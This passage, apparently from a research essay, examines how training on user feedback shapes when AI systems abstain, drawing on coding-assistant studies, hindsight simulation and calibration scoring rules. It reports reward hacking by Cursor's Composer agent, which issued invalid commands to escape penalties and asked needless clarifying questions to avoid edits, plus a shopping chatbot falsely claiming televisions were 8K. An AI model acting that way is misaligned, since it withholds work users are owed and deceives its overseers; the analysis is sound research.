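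Choosing "None of the above" differs from saying "I don't know", because it asserts that every listed answer is wrong. But if the effect carries over to conversation, a few thumbs-up ratings for telling users that St John's wort is safe to take with the pill could make a chatbot less likely to admit uncertainty the next time someone asks. Training on later outcomes could reverse this only if the company learned that the answer was wrong.

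## When does behavioural feedback teach a system to hold back?

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, is the clearest case in which training on users' reactions made an AI system abstain more. Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts her next edit and displays it if it is confident enough. She can press a key to accept the prediction or keep typing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained the model on these choices. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

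$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows the suggestion above that point and stays silent below it. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to suggest further edits elsewhere in the code.

C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported the new model's release that September. The model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accept roughly as many suggestions as before. If they used to accept 30 out of every 100, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Some of the improvement may come from better suggestions, so not every withheld suggestion was necessarily unwanted. But behavioural feedback clearly didn't push this system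 towards always answering.

### Who decides what silence is worth

Programmers' reactions determine $p$, but Cursor chose the three rewards. In the earlier notation, with $u$ for an accepted suggestion, $v$ for the penalty on a rejected one and $r$ for silence, showing a suggestion pays when

$$p>\frac{v+r}{u+v}.$$

If Cursor had scored silence at −0.1, the threshold for making a suggestion would have been 15%, and at +0.1 it would have been 35%. If it had scored each acceptance as 1 and everything else as 0, the model would have done best to make a suggestion every time. Meta's love-reaction labels worked this way. Programmers could behave identically under all of these scoring rules.

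A designer can try to base the threshold on what users gain. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, measured a suggestion's value by the time it saves. A programmer who sees a suggestion has to check it. She may then edit it if she accepts it, or write the code herself if she doesn't. Leaving aside the delay while the system generates the suggestion, showing it saves time on average when

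$$P(\text{accept})>\frac{T_{\text{check}}}{T_{\text{write}}-T_{\text{edit}}}.$$

If checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, writing the code takes 30 and editing an accepted suggestion takes 10, the threshold is 25%, as in Cursor's example. But Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well from usage logs. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they predicted the chance of acceptance and hid suggestions when it fell below a cut-off.

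They tested this on two weeks of logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. Their system could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. At a more aggressive setting, it could have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%. That setting would also have hidden about a fifth of all the suggestions that programmers had accepted. On these figures, it would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 38%. The paper reports 45.6%, but its formula subtracts too few of the accepted suggestions that the system would have hidden.

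GitHub later added a minimal version of this method to Copilot. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* reported that better filtering had raised the acceptance rate by a relative 6%, which would take a rate of 22.5% to about 24%.

### What silence teaches the model

Mozannar and colleagues could count the good suggestions their system would have hidden, but only because Copilot had already shown those suggestions to users. A system that hides suggestions in live use can't make this count, because users never see the suggestions it hides.

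Cursor's training method lets the model behave partly at random and then makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Each update follows the average of

$$R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model did, $R$ is the reward, $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to that action. When the model shows nothing, $R$ is 0 and the whole term disappears. In this basic form of the method, the model becomes quieter only because rejections make it less likely to show suggestions. No reaction confirms that a particular silence was right.

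The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every one and a half to two hours. This is still a form of apple tasting, because once the model is almost always silent in some situation, it gets very little evidence about whether programmers would now welcome a suggestion there.

When a code completion tool wrongly stays silent, programmers can sometimes reveal the mistake by asking for a suggestion. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) studied a plugin that made suggestions automatically after certain characters, such as a full stop, and otherwise only when the programmer pressed a shortcut. These requests made up more than a quarter of the test data. The researchers treated each one as a sign that the plugin should have made a suggestion,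 but their figures imply that programmers rejected about half of the suggestions they had asked for. A request therefore shows that the programmer wanted help, but not that the withheld suggestion was good. Programmers also had no shortcut for confirming that the plugin was right to stay silent.

Learning when to hold back didn't reliably raise acceptance when De Moor and colleagues tried four filters with 34 developers over two weeks. The filters blocked 29% to 39% of requests, but the best had an acceptance rate of 1.44%, compared with 1.42% without a learned filter, and the other three did worse.

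### Acceptance is not correctness

A model trained on Tab's rewards learns how likely people are to accept a suggestion. Suppose programmers accept a certain kind of code 40% of the time, but it is right only 10% of the time. Showing it 100 times earns a total reward of $40\times0.75-60\times0.25=15$, so the model keeps showing it. At least 30 of the 40 accepted suggestions are wrong. Suppose each of those takes a minute to repair, and writing the code by hand takes 30 seconds. Programmers then spend an average of at least 45 seconds on repairs per accepted suggestion, longer than it would take to write the code themselves. A reward based only on acceptance leaves out these repairs, but Mozannar and colleagues' formula counts them as editing time, so a system using it would stay silent.

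For much of what Tab does, acceptance is a good sign of correctness. Tab predicts what the programmer is about to do, and she is the best judge of that. If she is renaming a variable and Tab offers to rename it on the next line, she can see at once whether that is what she wants. But she is less likely to spot a subtle mistake in ten lines of unfamiliar code.

Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion without judging the code. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an earlier study by Mozannar's team, 21 programmers reviewed their own Copilot sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each point. They accepted 98% of suggestions when they were putting off thinking about them until later, but only 12% when they were thinking about new code to write. A company that treated acceptance as approval would therefore record the most approval for suggestions that programmers had not yet thought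 through.

Rejections can be equally uninformative. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) counts "blind" rejections, which come within 0.3 seconds and often mean the programmer had no time to read the suggestion. They made up 8.7% of rejections when suggestions appeared without a delay, and 0.36% when the tool adjusted its delay to the programmer's responses. A model that treated blind rejections as judgements of the code would learn to withhold code that had been rejected because it appeared too early.

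A filter can even raise the acceptance rate without access to the suggested code. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) trained one on signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances. It blocked a request when it predicted a 10% or lower chance of acceptance. In use, it blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate for the suggestions shown rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. The most influential signal was how often the programmer had recently accepted suggestions. The filter can't have learned which code was correct, because it runs before the code is generated.

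The filter probably didn't cause the whole rise. In tests on earlier data, it removed about 42% of the suggestions that programmers would reject and 3.5% of those they would accept. That would raise the acceptance rate only to about 27%. Accepted suggestions also rose from 18% to 22% of all requests, including the blocked ones. Blocking suggestions can't directly produce more acceptances, so something else must have changed too. Al Awad and colleagues compared two periods without random assignment, and only nine people used the tool regularly, so their tasks or familiarity with it may have differed between the periods.

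*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar role for habit. It analysed 66,329 interactions at a technology company and predicted acceptance with 92% accuracy on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The version of the programmer's editor and the share of suggestions she had accepted before were among the most important predictors. The editor version partly stands in for the version of the AI model, so it may carry some information about the suggestions' quality, but her past acceptance rate may mostly reflect her habits.

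A company that compares models by how often users accept their suggestions can also choose the less helpful one. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 243 people on programming tasks, some with AI help and some without. Participants accepted 5% of suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% from the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Yet people helped by the larger model, through suggestions or chat, finished tasks about a minute faster than people without AI, while those helped by the smaller model were slightly slower than people without AI. Neither the difference in acceptance nor the time saved was statistically significant, so the result is only suggestive.

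### Short suggestions and careless acceptance

*When to Show a Suggestion?* also warns about using acceptance as a reward. The warning concerns which suggestion to show, not whether to show one. A programmer is more likely to accept the first line of a solution than the whole solution, because there is less to get wrong. If each of five lines has an independent 80% chance of being what she wants, the first line will suit her 80% of the time and all five only 33%. A model rewarded for acceptance could therefore learn to offer fragments.

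To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict acceptance and had it score correct solutions to 164 Python problems, each cut off at every possible point. When the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token, such as the word "return". When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the scores did not clearly favour short fragments. The model was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show that every reward based on acceptance would have this effect.

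According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company had a similar problem when it originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and it now also counts how many accepted characters programmers keep. An early version of its later training produced long suggestions padded with comments, until the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

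Even when people can check a suggestion, they may not. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students a completion tool that occasionally offered a deliberately unsuitable line, such as one that decreased a counter when the student needed to increase it. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the planted ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is automatic, since someone who accepts everything will accept the bad lines too. But the students who accepted the most suggestions, and so supplied the most positive feedback, were often the least discriminating. These were students in one course working on one problem, and professionals may check more carefully.

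### Composer's clarifying questions

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, instead held back too much. It carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described two ways it had learned to avoid bad rewards.

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

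The other trick was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but it found that the incentive under its reward function "never reverses", so the model kept asking more questions and making fewer edits.

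A score of zero for asking doesn't explain this by itself. Silence also earns zero under Tab's rewards, but a confident suggestion earns more, so the incentive reverses at 25%. Cursor blames a "quirk" in the reward function and doesn't give the formula. One simple reward that would have the same effect penalises bad edits by $c$ and gives nothing for good ones. An edit with probability $p$ of being good then earns

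$$-(1-p)\,c,$$

which is below zero unless the model is certain. Asking is better at every lower level of confidence. If good edits earned $b$ as well, editing would pay above $c/(b+c)$, the ordinary confidence threshold.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because users are trying to get work done. In this case, however, Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The rate was falling steeply, so Cursor changed the reward to stabilise it. Monitoring worked because the drift was large. A small fall could mean that the model was asking more useless questions or more useful ones, and Cursor couldn't tell which from the rate alone.

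Cursor's scoring favoured clarifying questions, but Meta's models of thumbs-up ratings disfavoured them. Whether feedback is biased towards or against abstention therefore depends on both how a company scores abstention and what its users prefer.

### A medical question

The user who takes the contraceptive pill asks a chatbot about St John's wort, and the company trains the chatbot with Tab's three rewards. The company scores "I don't know" at 0 and counts an answer as accepted if she doesn't object, or rejected if she complains or gives a thumbs-down.

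The company can easily copy the fixed value for abstention by scoring "I don't know" as 0, however much users dislike hearing it. This removes the direct penalty for abstaining, but the reward for answering still depends on the user's reaction. If users accept 95% of confident answers about herbs and medicines, an answer earns 0.70 on average, so the chatbot maximizes its reward by always answering.

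Raising the threshold might not help. Suppose 95% of users accept the false reassurance that the combination is safe, but only 90% accept the correct warning, because some dislike the news. With a threshold of 93%, the chatbot would withhold the warning and give the reassurance. Changing the value of abstention can make the chatbot answer more or less often, but it can't make the chatbot withhold only the wrong answers if users are no less likely to accept them than the right ones.

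Unlike the contraceptive user, a programmer can often make that distinction immediately. Composer, which mostly works on short tasks, gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas a contraceptive failure might go unnoticed for weeks.

Rejecting a code suggestion also takes almost no effort, since the programmer just keeps typing. The chatbot's user would have to ask a pharmacist or search for reliable guidance to have good reason to reject its answer, which is what she was hoping to avoid. She is therefore likely to accept answers that she would reject if checking took no effort. The programmer can often undo a wrong suggestion after accepting it, but the user may not be able to undo the consequences of a wrong answer about her pill.

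When Tab suggests nothing, the programmer can easily overlook it, because she didn't ask for a suggestion and can write the code herself. A value of 0 is reasonable in that case. The contraceptive user did ask a question, so "I don't know" leaves her with a problem, and how bad that is depends on whether she can easily reach a pharmacist. A single value for every abstention would be too high in some conversations and too low in others.

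Some chatbot behaviours meet these conditions much better. When a chatbot ends a reply by offering to turn the text into a table, the user can tell at once whether she wants one. She loses nothing by ignoring the offer, and would hardly notice if it never appeared. A company could probably use her reactions to teach the chatbot when to stop making such offers.

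## Can later outcomes or checks on withheld answers fill the gap?

A company can wait to judge an answer until the user has acted on it, then collect evidence of how things turned out, known as a delayed outcome signal. Suppose a chatbot tells the user who takes the contraceptive pill that St John's wort is safe, and she gives the answer a thumbs up. If she becomes pregnant two months later and the company finds out, it can count the answer as a failure. Waiting can therefore raise the detection rate, which gives the chatbot more reason to abstain when it is unsure.

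### What later signals record

For code, the later evidence is often already in the user's files. In a live comparison test of Composer, Jackson and colleagues found that after training on users' responses, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction. Whether an edit stays is better evidence than whether the user accepted it, because an edit that stays has survived some further work on the code. Follow-up messages reveal only problems that the programmer has noticed. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the drop in complaints.

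Persistence measures only the edits that Composer made. Suppose 80 of 100 edits stay in the code, and the model then learns to withhold ten doubtful ones. The rate rises to 83% if five of the ten would have stayed, and to 81% if seven would have. The company would see an improvement either way, even if some of the withheld edits were worth offering.

When the chatbot gives advice, the company usually has to ask the user what happened. People do act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. The company could use a follow-up survey to ask how the advice worked out.

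Some users express regret without being asked. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs that users had acted against their own values, such as "I regretted it instantly". They found such signs in about 270 conversations (0.018%), which also tended to get poor ratings. The true number is probably higher, because the method examines one conversation at a time and a user who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

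Long-run retention, or whether people still use a product months later, covers users who never complain, but people may keep using a product that serves them badly. In a three-week experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 1,364 people discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. If people's actual use matches their stated preferences, a company that chose versions by retention would favour the sycophantic one.

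A late signal is useful only if it measures how well the user was served. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues for training AI systems towards long-term individual and social well-being instead of immediate satisfaction. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode with this aim. A company could also ask the users who opt in to take part in follow-up surveys.

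### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid waiting for real outcomes by using reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what happens as a result, and an evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

In the main experiment by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot advised shoppers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, decided what to buy, if anything, and compared the service from two conversations. In ordinary training, the shopper made the comparison straight after its decision. In hindsight training, it first learned whether the product met its requirements. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons to train the chatbot.

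They also calculated how much the shopper really gained. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,200 scored 0.8.

A small Llama model trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' real gain fell to −0.71. Training on simulated hindsight gave a satisfaction rating of 0.41 and a real gain of 0.18. In one example, the shopper wanted an 8K television and none was available. The model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of the televisions were 8K, while the model trained on simulated hindsight truthfully said that none was. The truthful answer was not an abstention, but it disappoints the user in much the same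 way.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer Llama model with 200 people. Each participant talked to one version, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
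| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after outcomes were known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real gain | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

The closest evidence on abstention comes from a privacy test in which Liang and colleagues asked the models for people's email addresses, although the training had covered only shopping. The original model refused 62% of the time and disclosed a correct address in 13% of all replies. The figures were 58% and 16% for the version trained on immediate feedback, and 71% and 9% for the one trained with hindsight. Hindsight training therefore seems to have increased justified refusals, though this test doesn't show whether it also increased refusals of harmless requests.

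The method works by changing whose beliefs determine the feedback. Let $U(s)$ be the value to the user of a state of the world $s$. The two kinds of feedback reward the averages

$$V_{\text{immediate}}=E_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=E_{s\sim w}[U(s)].$$

Here $b$ is the evaluator's belief after the conversation, and $w$ is the simulator's. The chatbot can raise the first average by making the evaluator too optimistic. It can't raise the second this way, because the simulator ignores the chatbot's claims. Even when the small chatbot's own model served as the simulator, the real gain was positive, at 0.12.

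But a simulator can't supply facts it doesn't have. In the shop, the researchers had written the product descriptions, so they knew which purchases were suitable. If a simulator wrongly represents St John's wort as safe to take with the pill, it will simulate a user who takes both and stays well, and the evaluator will approve of the false reassurance.

### Newer forms of hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes its hindsight from the user's next message. The method measures how that message changes the probability that the model gives to each token of its earlier answer:

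$$\log \pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_i$ is one token of the answer, $y_{<i}$ is the text before it and $o$ is the next message. Training discourages tokens that become less likely given $o$. If a user complains that she asked for only "yes" or "no", the model learns to drop the explanation it gave. But if she writes "thanks" after a false reassurance about a herb, nothing in her message indicates that the answer was wrong.

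*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) simulates how particular users would engage with items they might see. The simulator changes its predictions when the researchers add negative feedback to a user's history. A tool like this might predict how a user would have reacted to a withheld answer, but even a perfect prediction would not reveal whether the answer was right.

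A real outcome can provide information that neither the user nor a simulator had. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to predict events that have already happened, hiding anything published after the time of the prediction, and scores them on how the events turned out. Most public events turn out the same way whether or not a chatbot predicts them, so a company could check a prediction that the chatbot withheld if it had kept a record of it.

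*Learning through Discernment* compared users' reactions with real outcomes in simulated customer service. The customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had completed their request, and they often thanked it after a failure. A small model learned from the conversations that customers seemed happy with, but only 20% of those had succeeded. After 30 days, its success rate on test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. A version that learned from the database also fell overall, to 13%, perhaps because most of its lessons came from airline tasks. On those tasks, it reached 35%, compared with 2% for the version that learned from reactions. The study suggests that future systems could learn from later events such as returned items and cancelled bookings.

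### What waiting leaves out

A follow-up survey can restore some of the incentive to abstain. Suppose users give the fair ratings from earlier (+1, −3 and 0) but notice only 20% of errors straight away, so the chatbot has no incentive to abstain. A month later the company sends a survey, and 40% of users reply. By then, three-quarters of those who had missed an error have discovered it. If the company counts everyone who doesn't reply as satisfied, the detection rate rises to 44% and the threshold for answering to 43%. If it counts only users who reply, the detection rate is 80% and the threshold is 69%, close to the correct 75%. But the second method assumes that users who reply are like those who don't, and those who suffered the most harm may have stopped using the product.

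After an abstention, the same signals give little of the information the company needs.

| Later signal | After an answer | After "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit stays in the code | The programmer kept the edit | There is no edit to keep |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | The user disliked the answer or noticed an error | The user still wants an answer |
| Survey | How things went after the answer | How things went without it |
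| Expressed regret | The user wishes she hadn't followed the answer | The user may regret having asked |
| Retention | The user still finds the product worthwhile | The user still finds the product worthwhile |

In the human experiment by Liang and colleagues, shoppers who didn't buy also learned nothing further, because they had no purchase to check. Even if the contraceptive user reported her pharmacist's advice a month later, the company would still need to know which answer the chatbot had withheld.

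Delayed outcomes also depend on things other than the advice. The pill can fail without St John's wort, and a user who was correctly warned may take the herb anyway. *Tailored to you* cites evidence that people are less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justifies it badly, so outcomes can depend on how persuasive an answer was as well as whether it was right. If 1% of users had a bad outcome after good advice and 2% after bad advice, a company would need to follow about 2,300 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

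Learning from such evidence is slow. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so evidence that arrives after four weeks could be about a model more than 130 versions old. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from older versions increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since the user will judge a finished result.

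But rare lessons may not be enough. In another experiment in *Learning through Discernment*, four small models in a simulated shop learned from users' reactions, which gave them about two lessons a day, most of them correct. They scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks but 9 to 22 after 60 days. Models that learned from about 20 verified successes a day stayed near 62. The study doesn't establish that the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

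Privacy limits what a company can collect. To learn whether its AI system's advice on contraception worked, the company would have to link a user's conversation to whether a pregnancy followed. Many users wouldn't agree to this, and those who did might not be typical. A small model that runs and learns on the user's device could keep the evidence there, but the company would then have less data to improve the model for everyone else.

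### Grading answers that nobody saw

A company can learn what the chatbot would have said by having it write a draft answer even when it abstains. The company records the draft, and an expert grades it later. The user sees only "I don't know", so a wrong draft can't mislead her.

Suppose a chatbot marks 1,000 questions about herbs and medicines for abstention. A pharmacist grades 50 of the drafts, chosen at random, and finds that 15 are right. The estimated accuracy is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of

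$$0.30\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{50}},$$

or roughly 17% to 43%. The whole interval lies below the 75% threshold, so abstaining was correct on average. At the values used above, each answer would have left the user worse off by about 1.8. If the pharmacist spends ten minutes on each draft, the check takes just over eight hours.

The average can still hide over-abstention. The 1,000 questions might include 200 on which the drafts are right 90% of the time and 800 on which they are right 15% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 30%, but the chatbot should answer the 200. A random sample of 50 would contain only about ten of them, and nine correct out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The company would have to grade more drafts and group them by something available before the chatbot answers, such as the topic or the chatbot's confidence.

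The draft also has to resemble the answer the chatbot would have given. A model trained to say "I don't know" may guess carelessly when told to answer anyway. Some code-suggestion filters act before the model has written anything, so the company would have to pay to generate drafts it never intended to show.

An AI grader would be cheaper than a pharmacist, but *Future-as-Label* points out that AI judges usually work from the same information as the model they judge and can pass on their own biases. A grader that wrongly rates the herb as safe would approve the false reassurance and count the abstention as a mistake.

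Using the grades as a reward can also favour a less accurate system, as Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) show with two classifiers in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*. Each faces 100 cases, answers 60 and withholds 40. Both answer all 50 easy cases correctly. On the 50 harder ones, classifier A would be right 80% of the time and classifier B 60% of the time. A score proposed by Condessa and colleagues in 2017 gives a point for each right answer shown and each wrong answer withheld. B scores 72 and A scores 66, although B abstains on the same kinds of case and is less accurate. A chatbot trained to raise this score could do so by writing worse drafts. Taking the drafts from a fixed copy of the model would remove that incentive.

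### Releasing a random few

Outside evaluators often can't see a company's drafts. Choe and colleagues show how evaluators can still estimate the quality of withheld answers if the system sometimes answers when it would normally abstain. Their counterfactual score is the average score a system would get if it were never allowed to abstain. In the example above, this score is 90% for A and 80% for B.

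The estimate depends on two assumptions. One is that the hidden scores are "missing at random", meaning that among cases that look the same to the evaluator, the decision to abstain does not depend on whether the answer would have been right. This holds for fresh test questions if the evaluator sees everything the system used to decide. It could fail if a chatbot knew about a user's other medicines and the evaluator saw only her last question.

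The other assumption, called positivity, is that the system has at least a small chance of answering every kind of question. If it always abstains on questions about herbal remedies, we can't tell from its other answers how well it would have answered them. Chatbots sometimes satisfy this assumption by accident, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the requests for a cartoon synopsis.

Suppose the chatbot releases each of its 1,000 withheld answers with a 5% probability. About 50 come out, and each stands for 20. If 15 are right, the estimate is 300 right answers out of 1,000, or 30%, as before. Choe and colleagues improve on this weighting by adding a model that predicts the score of each answer:

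$$\hat\psi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(X_i)+\frac{1-R_i}{1-\hat\pi(X_i)}\big(S_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\big)\right].$$

$\hat\mu(X_i)$ is the predicted score for question $X_i$, and $\hat\pi(X_i)$ is the estimated probability of abstaining. $R_i$ is 1 if the system abstained and 0 if it answered, and $S_i$ is the actual score. If the predicted score is 40% for every question and the answers the system gives show that this is ten points too high, the formula corrects the estimate to 30%.

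In simulations with 2,000 cases each, the researchers' 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers 5% of the time, as expected. Intervals based on extrapolating from the answered cases, using the same type of prediction model, missed it 64% of the time.

To use these methods, the evaluator must know whether each released answer was right, and can't learn this from users' complaints. So the company would still need the pharmacist, who could have graded the drafts without anyone receiving them. Releasing 50 answers, 35 of them wrong, would have left users worse off by about 90 in total.

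Releasing withheld answers to users can show what people do with them, which grading can't. Nobody can look up whether a particular person should leave her job the way a pharmacist can check a fact about a drug, but a company could compare people who randomly received advice with people who didn't. It should do this only when the stakes are low and users have agreed to take part. Warning them that an answer is unreliable would make the experiment safer, but it would then test a hedged answer instead of the one the chatbot withheld.

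For systems where safety matters, Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to reveal a small, agreed share of withheld predictions to evaluators, but not to the public. This could expose companies that use abstention to avoid blame. They cite a US investigation of 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. Counting only what happened while Autopilot was in control would make it look safer than it was.

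### When the withheld answer is dangerous

For dangerous requests, releasing withheld answers to users at random is unacceptable at any rate. If a chatbot released 5% of its withheld instructions for making a poison, someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting them. At a lower rate, they would just have to ask more often. The people they might poison have not agreed to the experiment. The company therefore has to violate positivity deliberately for such requests and rely on tests with trusted evaluators. Someone could steal the dangerous drafts even if no user sees them, so evaluators may have to judge the request without a full draft.

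Grading these drafts for truth would also give the wrong result. If 45 of 50 withheld poison recipes were accurate, the 90% accuracy would exceed the 75% threshold, and the chatbot would seem to abstain too often. Evaluators instead have to judge how much harm an answer could do, how much it adds to what people can easily find elsewhere, and what legitimate users lose when the chatbot refuses.

Suppose a share $q$ of the people who ask would misuse the answer, each causing harm $H$, while everyone else gains $b$. Answering does more good than harm only if

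$$q<\frac{b}{b+H}.$$

With $b=1$ and $H=1{,}000$, the chatbot should refuse if even one asker in 1,000 would misuse the answer. An expert can estimate $H$ from the draft, but not $q$, because honest and malicious people can send the same request. Evaluators who disagree about $q$ may have nothing to check, unlike pharmacists who disagree about a drug interaction and can consult a reference work.

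Some refusals are easier to grade because a written policy determines the right result. *Learning through Discernment* includes customer-service tests in which the correct response to some airline requests was to refuse. An evaluator could confirm this by comparing the final database with what the policy allowed.

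## Can a scoring rule reward correct abstention?

If a company knows whether each answer was right, it can set rewards that make abstaining worthwhile whenever the AI system's confidence is too low. Let $t$ be the confidence threshold the company wants. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores on average

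$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 only when $p$ is above $t$. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3 used for the herbal remedy, and one of 95% gives 19.

Kalai and colleagues use an equivalent version in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores $t$. They find this easier to understand, because a model that gets 75% credit for abstaining should obviously guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

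### Scoring stated confidence

The threshold score requires the company to pick $t$ in advance, though the right threshold differs between users and questions. Alternatively, the model can state its confidence with each answer, and the company or the user can apply a threshold afterwards. This works only if the score rewards the model for stating its confidence honestly. Proper scoring rules do this, and the best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

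Let $q$ be the stated confidence, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, written here so that higher is better, is $-(q-c)^2$. Its average is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$. The term before it is zero when $q=p$ and negative otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the highest average score. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.24 on average if it reports 60% and 0.33 if it reports 90%.

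The Brier score alone would make a bad reward. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, gets a perfect score of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding the Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

If the model reports its confidence honestly, this reward averages $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance that its answer is right, so the model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model reporting honest confidence would average about −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, less than the 0 it would get for an answer certain to be wrong.

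RLCR is closely related to the threshold score. Multiplying the threshold score by $1-t$ gives $c-t$ for an answer and 0 for an abstention. If a model with stated confidence $q$ answers at every threshold below $q$, twice its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$2\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt=2cq-q^2=c-(q-c)^2,$$

because $c^2=c$. Training with RLCR therefore amounts to training for every threshold at once.

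Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one experiment, they trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason for doubt. In another experiment, they trained it on 15,000 maths problems. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

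| Training | Accuracy on similar tasks | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
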